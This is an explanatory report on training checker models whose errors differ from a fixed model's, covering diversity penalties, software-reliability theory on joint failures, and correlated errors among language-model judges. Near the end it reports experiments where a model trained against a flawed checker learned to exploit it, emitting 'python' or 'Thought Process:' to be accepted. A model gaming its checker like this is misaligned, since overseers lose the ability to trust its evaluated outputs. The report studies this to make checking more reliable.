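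One reason for the harm at λ = 1 is that a strong penalty of this type trains the new network to be less confident in answers that the frozen ensemble already gets right. Suppose the frozen ensemble gives the right class a probability of 1 on a training example, while the new network gives it p and puts the rest on one wrong class. The new network's loss is then −ln p − 1.41λ(1 − p). For any λ below 0.71, this loss is lowest at p = 1, so the network still learns the right answer. At λ = 1, it is lowest at p = 0.71. This effect can't be the only reason, because accuracy had already fallen a little below the unpenalised level at λ = 0.5.

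*Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble* and the time-series work illustrate two problems that arise when the frozen model makes no training errors. The exact penalty has almost no effect, and a penalty on distance alone can only push the new network away from correct answers.

Abdullayev and colleagues avoid both by penalising similar features instead of similar outputs. They train each new network on a loss that gives equal weight to cross-entropy and a measure of overlap with the last-layer features of every earlier network. Two networks can give the same correct answer and still keep the penalty low if they reach it from different features.

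Across the 128 data sets, four networks trained this way were significantly more accurate than four trained independently, and about as accurate as five. But with two networks, the case closest to pairing a fixed model with a second one, the improvement was marginal. Abdullayev and colleagues suggest that two independently trained networks already differ enough that the penalty adds little. They don't report the accuracy of the penalised network alone.

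A penalty on features requires access to the fixed model's internals, which a company that rents the model may not have. With access, the penalty requires modest additional computing resources. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) trains its networks in sequence, saves each finished network's features for all the training examples, and treats them as constants when it trains the next, so only one network has to be in training at a time.

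*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tests something closer to a one-sided version of negative correlation learning on small language models. A branch splits off from a partly trained parent model, and only the branch is rewarded for differing from the parent. The parent isn't frozen, but the branch doesn't affect its training.

At a reward strength of 0.5, the disagreement between the models rose by 47.5%. Their average loss rose by 0.0026 bits per byte of text, while the ensemble's loss fell by only 0.0009. The reward did not affect the parent, so the whole increase in average loss must come from the branch. In a pair, the branch's own loss would have risen by about twice that increase, or 0.0052 bits per byte.

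In an ensemble that combines probabilities by their geometric mean, a reward strength of 1 more than doubled the disagreement across several model sizes, but the rise in average loss offset between 93% and 106% of the added disagreement. With ordinary averages, the reward made the ensemble worse at every size. The trade-off is therefore no easier when only one model has to differ, because all the extra loss falls on that model.

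The name of a penalty can be misleading. *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Segmentation* (2019) trained a network from scratch without labels, linked to a fixed reference network only by a "diversity loss" based on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead a model. The new network quickly converged towards the reference but ended somewhat less accurate, by an amount proportional to the size of the changes. In this set-up, the diversity loss mainly made the new network copy the fixed one, while keeping the copy from becoming exact.

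### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Another group of methods lets the new model agree with the fixed one on the training data and makes it disagree elsewhere. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced one called D-BAT. It first trains f₁ in the usual way and then trains f₂ to minimise

loss on the training data + α × agreement with f₁ on other data

The other data are unlabelled and come from a different distribution, and α sets the weight on disagreement. The method doesn't need f₁ to make training errors, so the vanishing penalty isn't a problem.

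The aim is to find a different rule that fits the training data equally well. Suppose all the training photographs of cows have grass in the background and all those of camels have sand. A classifier f₁ that uses only the background fits these photographs perfectly. If the unlabelled data include cows on sand, f₁ will classify them as camels. To disagree with f₁ on those cows and still fit the training data, f₂ has to use something other than the background, such as the shape of the animal.

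However, the objective also rewards f₂ for disagreeing when f₁ has already learned the right rule. With two classes, disagreeing with a correct answer means giving a wrong one. If f₁ is right on 70% of the unlabelled inputs and f₂ disagrees on every one of those inputs, f₂ is right on only 30%. With more classes, f₂ can disagree with a wrong answer and still be wrong. The objective uses no labels for these inputs, so it can't distinguish useful from harmful disagreement, but measuring errors on held-out labelled data can.

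DivDis also rewards disagreement on unlabelled data, but it trains several classifiers together on one shared network, so it applies less directly to a fixed model.

The choice of unlabelled data also matters. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) notes that earlier disagreement methods need a separate dataset from outside the training distribution, and proposes a method that does not. Unlabelled data often mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020), which uses disagreement to detect inputs from new classes, argues that the models should disagree on the unfamiliar inputs but agree on the familiar ones. If the models disagree too little, the method misses new classes, and if they disagree too much, it flags familiar inputs as new.

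## Does a checker with negatively correlated errors catch more mistakes?

A checker catches more mistakes if it is right more often on the inputs that the fixed model gets wrong. Training the checker to make different errors from the model can improve its accuracy on those inputs, but it usually also increases false rejections. Most of the benefit comes from removing errors that the two models share, because the errors of two accurate classifiers can be only slightly negatively correlated.

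### Agreement instead of an average

As in the yes-or-no example in the first section, suppose users accept an output only if the checker agrees with the fixed model. Two predictions can then have an accurate average but fail as a comparison, or work as a comparison but have an inaccurate average.

| Fixed model's probability for the true class | Checker's probability for the true class | Average | Answer from the average | Result of the comparison |
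|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.595 | right | false rejection |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | wrong | caught error |

The fixed model's confidence can outweigh the checker's mistake when their outputs are averaged, but a comparison depends only on which class each model ranks first.

To count the outcomes, let e₁ be 1 on inputs where the fixed model is wrong and 0 elsewhere, and let e₂ do the same for the checker. Their averages are the two error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product e₁e₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the rate of joint failures. The definition of covariance then gives

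joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + cov(e₁, e₂)

Littlewood and colleagues derive the same equation for two known programs that run side by side. The term p₁p₂ is the rate at which both programs would fail if their errors were independent.

The fixed model's error rate, p₁, doesn't change. If training with a penalty raises the checker's error rate, p₂, joint failures become less frequent only if the covariance between the two models' errors falls by more than p₁ times the increase in p₂. For example, if the fixed model is wrong on 10% of inputs and the checker's error rate rises by 4 percentage points, the covariance must fall by more than 0.004.

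That condition is lenient, and false rejections are the bigger obstacle. Every checker error is either a joint failure or a false rejection, so the false rejection rate is p₂ minus the joint failure rate. If p₂ stays the same, lowering the joint failure rate raises the false rejection rate by the same amount.

### Two checkers for the same model

Suppose a fixed model is wrong on 10% of inputs. Checker A is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the model is also wrong on 3% of all inputs where A is wrong. Checker B is wrong on 9% of inputs, but B and the model are both wrong on only 1%.

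| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's error rate | 5% | 9% |
| Joint failures | 3% | 1% |
| Caught errors | 7% | 9% |
| False rejections | 2% | 8% |
| Accepted outputs | 91% | 83% |
| Errors among accepted outputs | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Covariance of the errors | 0.025 | 0.001 |

The covariance falls by 0.024, six times the required amount, so joint failures drop by 2 percentage points. Although B is less accurate than A, it is better at detecting the fixed model's errors, missing 10% of them compared with A's 30%.

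B also adds three false rejections for every joint failure it removes. If a person reviews each rejected output, reviews increase from 9% to 17% of inputs. B is then worth using only if an undetected error costs more than four reviews.

Even this comparison favours B, because it lets B reject more outputs. A's users could raise their rejection rate to 17% too, by also rejecting the outputs on which the two models agree with the least confidence. If they chose the extra 8% of inputs at random, joint failures would fall only to 2.7%. A would match B only if a quarter of the extra rejections were errors, compared with 3.3% of all the outputs that A accepts. Whether confidence scores are that informative depends on the models, so a fair test of a decorrelated checker should include this simpler alternative.

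### Negative covariance is not the goal

The next table shows three checkers for the same fixed model. None of them lets an error through.

| Checker | Error rate | Covariance | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Wrong on 9% of inputs, all of which the fixed model gets right | 9% | −0.009 | 9% |
| Always gives the opposite answer to the fixed model | 90% | −0.09 | 90% |

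A checker that rejects everything has the most negative covariance, so a penalty that favors negative covariance must leave enough weight on accuracy. Abe and colleagues found that stronger penalties shifted more of the disagreement to inputs that a standard ensemble gets right. If a checker works by comparing answers, such disagreement would cause false rejections.

The correlation also can't fall far below zero when errors are rare. The joint failure rate can't be negative, so the covariance can't be lower than −p₁p₂. For checker B that limit is −0.009, or a correlation of about −0.10. If each model is wrong on only 1% of inputs, the correlation can't fall below about −0.01. The correlation of the errors is 0.38 for A and 0.01 for B, so B achieves its result without negative correlation.

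A developer can also target the two kinds of mistake directly. Joint failures depend on the checker's error rate on inputs that the fixed model gets wrong, and false rejections depend on its error rate on the rest. Giving the fixed model's errors a weight of w in training changes the checker's average 0/1 loss to

w × joint failure rate + false rejection rate

Checkers A and B tie at w = 3, and B does better at higher weights. The exact diversity penalty for classifiers also reweights examples, but it does so by the models' probabilities instead of by how serious a missed error is. Both approaches need training data on which the fixed model makes errors.

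### Different wrong answers and mirrored errors

With more than two classes, both models can be wrong and still disagree, so comparing their answers catches some of these errors. Suppose the models give different answers on half of the inputs they both get wrong. Undetected errors then fall from 3% to 1.5% with checker A and from 1% to 0.5% with checker B, while false rejections stay the same. With ten classes, wrong answers chosen at random would match only one time in nine. Real mistakes tend to match more often, since two models may both read the same badly written 7 as a 1.

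Disagreement can help a checker even when an ensemble can't use it. If two language models favour different wrong tokens, averaging their predictions doesn't help, but comparing them shows that at least one model is wrong.

Detecting an error isn't always enough, however. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, count simultaneous errors as failures whether or not the wrong outputs match. They were considering critical systems, and assumed that no higher authority could take over and no safe state was available. A checker for such a system needs a fallback as well as a low rate of joint failures.

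Numerical outputs suit the penalty better. Suppose that users reject an output if it differs from the checker's by more than 3, and that the fixed model returns 12 when the target is 10. An independently trained checker that returns 10 leaves a gap of 2, so the error gets through. The mirrored checker for λ = 1 returns 8, and the gap of 4 triggers a rejection. From the formula for the best output in the previous section, the gap is

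f₁ − f₂ = (f₁ − t) × 2/(2 − λ)

At λ = 1 the gap is twice the fixed model's error. If the checker reached its best output exactly, this doubling would add no information, because users could halve the threshold instead. The mirroring helps when the checker makes its own errors. The figures below give the gaps for the example with a learnable error pattern of mean square 3, irregular quirks of mean square 1 and unrelated checker errors of mean square 1. They leave out the noise in the targets, which no comparison can detect.

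| λ | Mean squared gap | Part due to the checker's own errors | Correlation between gap and fixed model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 0.94 |

The checker's predictions are less accurate at λ = 1, but nobody uses them as predictions. Where the fixed model makes no error, the mirrored error is also zero, so in principle the penalty causes no false rejections. These results are derivations that assume the checker learns the mirrored targets as easily as the real ones.

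### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers studied joint failures long before anyone used language models as checkers. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation starts from all the programs that people might write for one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail on it, which later authors call the difficulty of x. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

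joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance in difficulty across inputs can't be negative, so two independently written programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the failures are independent only if practically every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose that 55% of programs fail on each hard input and 5% fail on each easy one, and that 10% of inputs are hard. On average, one program fails on 10% of inputs, and two programs both fail on 3.25%, more than three times the 1% expected if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

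The same reasoning applies to two networks that differ only in their random seeds, where θ(x) is the share of training runs that get x wrong. Training them separately can't make their errors negatively correlated on average.

Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They considered forced diversity, in which the two teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

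joint failure rate = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

This covariance can be negative if one method does well on the inputs where the other does badly. Suppose that programs from method A fail on 18% of one half of the inputs and 2% of the other half, and that method B has the opposite pattern. Each method then fails on an average of 10% of all inputs.

| Pair of programs | Joint failures |
|---|---|
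| Two from method A | 1.64% |
| Any two with independent failures | 1.00% |
| One from A, one from B | 0.36% |
| One from A, one from a method with a 25% failure rate on every input | 2.50% |

Littlewood and colleagues warn that a second method can be very different from the first and still make the pair worse if its programs are too unreliable. In the last row, for example, the covariance is zero, which is lower than for two programs from A, but the extra failures outweigh the benefit.

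Negative correlation learning resembles an extreme form of forced diversity, because it shapes the checker's difficulty function around one partner. That partner is a fixed model, so its chance of failure on each input is either 0 or 1. The expected joint failure rate is therefore p₁ times the checker's average difficulty on the inputs that the fixed model gets wrong. To reduce joint failures, training has to lower the difficulty on those inputs, but it doesn't have to raise it elsewhere.

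Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended the argument from a model of hardware and also concluded that forced diversity could in theory do better than independence. Showing that a real pair does so is much harder. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in one experiment and a negative one in another with artificial errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

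In John Knight and Nancy Leveson's classic 1986 experiment on this question, 27 programmers independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Yet groups of three that took a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. According to Littlewood and colleagues, some groups of three were still considerably less reliable than some single programs, so little can be inferred about any particular group from the average.

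They also describe an experiment closer to a fixed model with a checker. One program ran, an acceptance test checked its result, and a second program took over if the result failed. This arrangement masked about 70% of the first program's failures.

### Shared errors in language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with programs written by language models. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked for the program in three languages, giving 69 combinations. They then ran the same million random inputs through each of the 48 programs that had passed 200 preliminary tests.

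At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Clusters of shared failures spanned different languages and coding tools. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and changing the model or language doesn't remove the ambiguity. Their finding fits Eckhardt and Lee's account of difficulty.

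Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. More than two thirds of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs, so shared errors removed much of the possible gain.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes separating reliability from independence by dividing the actual gain from a vote by the gain expected if errors were independent. For the two checkers above, this ratio is 74% for A, which catches 7 points of error compared with the 9.5 expected under independence, and 99% for B.

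Many language-model checkers judge the fixed model's answer instead of answering the question themselves. The joint-failure formula still holds if e₂ marks a wrong verdict. The joint failure rate is then p₁ times the false-accept rate, the share of the fixed model's wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Models appear particularly poor at judging their own answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Tsui in which 14 openly available models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. At that rate, a model that is wrong on 10% of inputs and checks itself would leave errors uncorrected on about 6.5% of inputs. The contrast suggests that some of the failure shared by the model and its checker comes from how the checker receives the answer, not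 from a lack of knowledge.

Choosing a checker from another model family may reduce shared errors, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Han reports a 2026 result by Kohli that nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, supplied about as much information as two independent votes. The usual formula for this effective number of votes is M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ), where M is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It follows from the variance formula for an average, and it gives a correlation of about 0.44 for nine judges worth two votes.

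None of these studies trained a checker with an explicit penalty on the errors it shares with one fixed model. The overlap in errors among their programs and judges came from their data, design and task. The studies show that this overlap is large enough to be worth reducing, but the claim that a penalty would reduce joint failures rests on the algebra above. The experiments with frozen networks in the previous section come closest to testing that claim, but they measured the accuracy or error of the combined output, not joint failures and false rejections.

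### Asking the same checker again

Repeating a check and accepting only answers that pass every time catches more errors, but shared errors limit this gain too. Suppose that half of the fixed model's errors are easy to detect and half are hard, and that a checker accepts each easy one with probability 0.1 and each hard one with probability 0.5. Of 100 errors, 30 pass the first check on average. Of those 30, 25 are hard to detect, so 13 also pass the second check, rather than the 9 expected if the two checks were independent.

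Han develops this into a general theory. Let α be the probability that the checker accepts a particular wrong answer, and let m_k be the average of α^k over all the fixed model's errors. If the checker never rejects a correct answer and a share q of the answers is correct before checking, then after k checks

share of accepted answers that are correct = q/(q + (1 − q)m_k)

If the checks were independent, m_k would be the kth power of the average α, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. If α varies from error to error, m_k is larger, because the errors that pass earlier checks are the ones the checker is most likely to accept again. The next table shows Han's example, in which half of all answers are correct, the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

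| Number of checks | Wrong answers among accepted, independent checks | Wrong answers among accepted, correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Assuming independence understates the failure rate by a factor of about 20 with five checks and about 3,000 with ten. More checks can't remove errors that the checker always accepts. If half of the answers are correct and the checker can never detect 10% of the errors, at most 91% of the accepted answers can be correct.

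Repeated checks can do harm if the checker also rejects correct answers. In another of Han's examples, the checker accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but few correct answers are almost certain to pass. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty, because the later checks remove a larger proportion of the remaining correct answers than of the wrong ones that keep passing.

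Han's paper is a preprint, and its tests use only simulated data. They show that the method recovers a correlation built into the simulation, but they don't measure how large the correlation is for a real model and checker. The formulas also assume that all checks on one answer have the same probability of accepting it. That assumption fits repeated calls to one checker better than a mixture of different checkers, so Han's recommendation to switch to a different model family or source of evidence goes somewhat beyond the theory.

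A developer can estimate the correlation by collecting wrong answers from the fixed model and running the checker only twice on each. If the checker accepts 30% of them on a single check and 15.3% on both, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3. Han stresses that the wrong answers must come from the fixed model, because a checker can be good at detecting other errors and poor at detecting those. Finding errors that the checker always accepts takes many more repetitions, since five checks can hardly distinguish an acceptance probability of 0.97 from one of 1.

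Asking the fixed model for several answers has a similar problem. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small language model answer each of 24,998 mathematics questions eight times and scored the answers with rule-based checkers, which compare them with a reference answer. The checkers' errors on the eight answers had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Part of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question, which Xin did not separate from the effect of shared answer formats.

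### When the checked model changes

A checker trained to complement one model may work poorly with that model's replacement. Suppose the fixed model overestimates every house price by 2, and a checker trained at λ = 1 has learned to underestimate by 2. The supplier then replaces the fixed model. The table compares this checker with an independently trained one when the target is 10 and users reject any gap above 1.

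| Fixed model's output | Gap to the mirrored checker (8) | Gap to the independent checker (10) |
|---|---|---|
| 12, before the update | 4, caught error | 2, caught error |
| 10, bias corrected | 2, false rejection | 0, correct output accepted |
| 8, bias reversed | 0, joint failure | 2, caught error |

The independent checker gives the right result in all three cases. The mirrored checker was better at detecting errors before the update, but afterwards it rejects correct outputs or misses the new error.

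Classifiers can have the same problem. Checker B is wrong on 9% of inputs, and the original model is right on eight-ninths of those, so both fail on 1% of inputs. If a new model is wrong on only 5% of inputs, but half of its errors fall among B's, joint failures rise to 2.5%, even though the new model makes half as many errors as the old one.

Even without such specialised training, a checker can catch a smaller share of errors when the model it checks is stronger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers and their errors, reports that one checker, working without a reference answer, caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If the weaker model were wrong on 40% of inputs and the stronger on 10%, wrong answers would fall by three quarters, but wrong answers that the checker missed would fall only from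 12.8% to 8.3% of inputs.

The same checker rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A stronger model may therefore have its correct answers rejected more often on the problems that its predecessor couldn't solve.

Xin's results suggest the same for rule-based checkers. In a partial run with a larger model, the correlation of the checker errors rose from 0.53 to 0.66. This comparison is preliminary and has no confidence interval. Xin also cites earlier work in which rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers as models improved, because stronger models wrote correct answers in more varied forms.

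The loss can be much faster if the checked model trains on the checker's verdicts, because training then rewards any output that the checker wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Training against this checker reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another case, a language-model judge tended to accept typical opening phrases of an explanation, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". A checker whose errors were initially independent of the model's can thus end up missing nearly all of the model's errors.

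A pair with a fixed model avoids this kind of drift, but a company that rents a model may not control when the supplier updates it. After an update, the developer has to collect the new model's errors, measure the joint failures again and possibly retrain the checker. This can take many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a single program must pass about 4,600 test inputs without a failure to give 99% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. They call it conservative to treat a program as new after every repair, and the same caution applies to a checker when the model it checks has changed.
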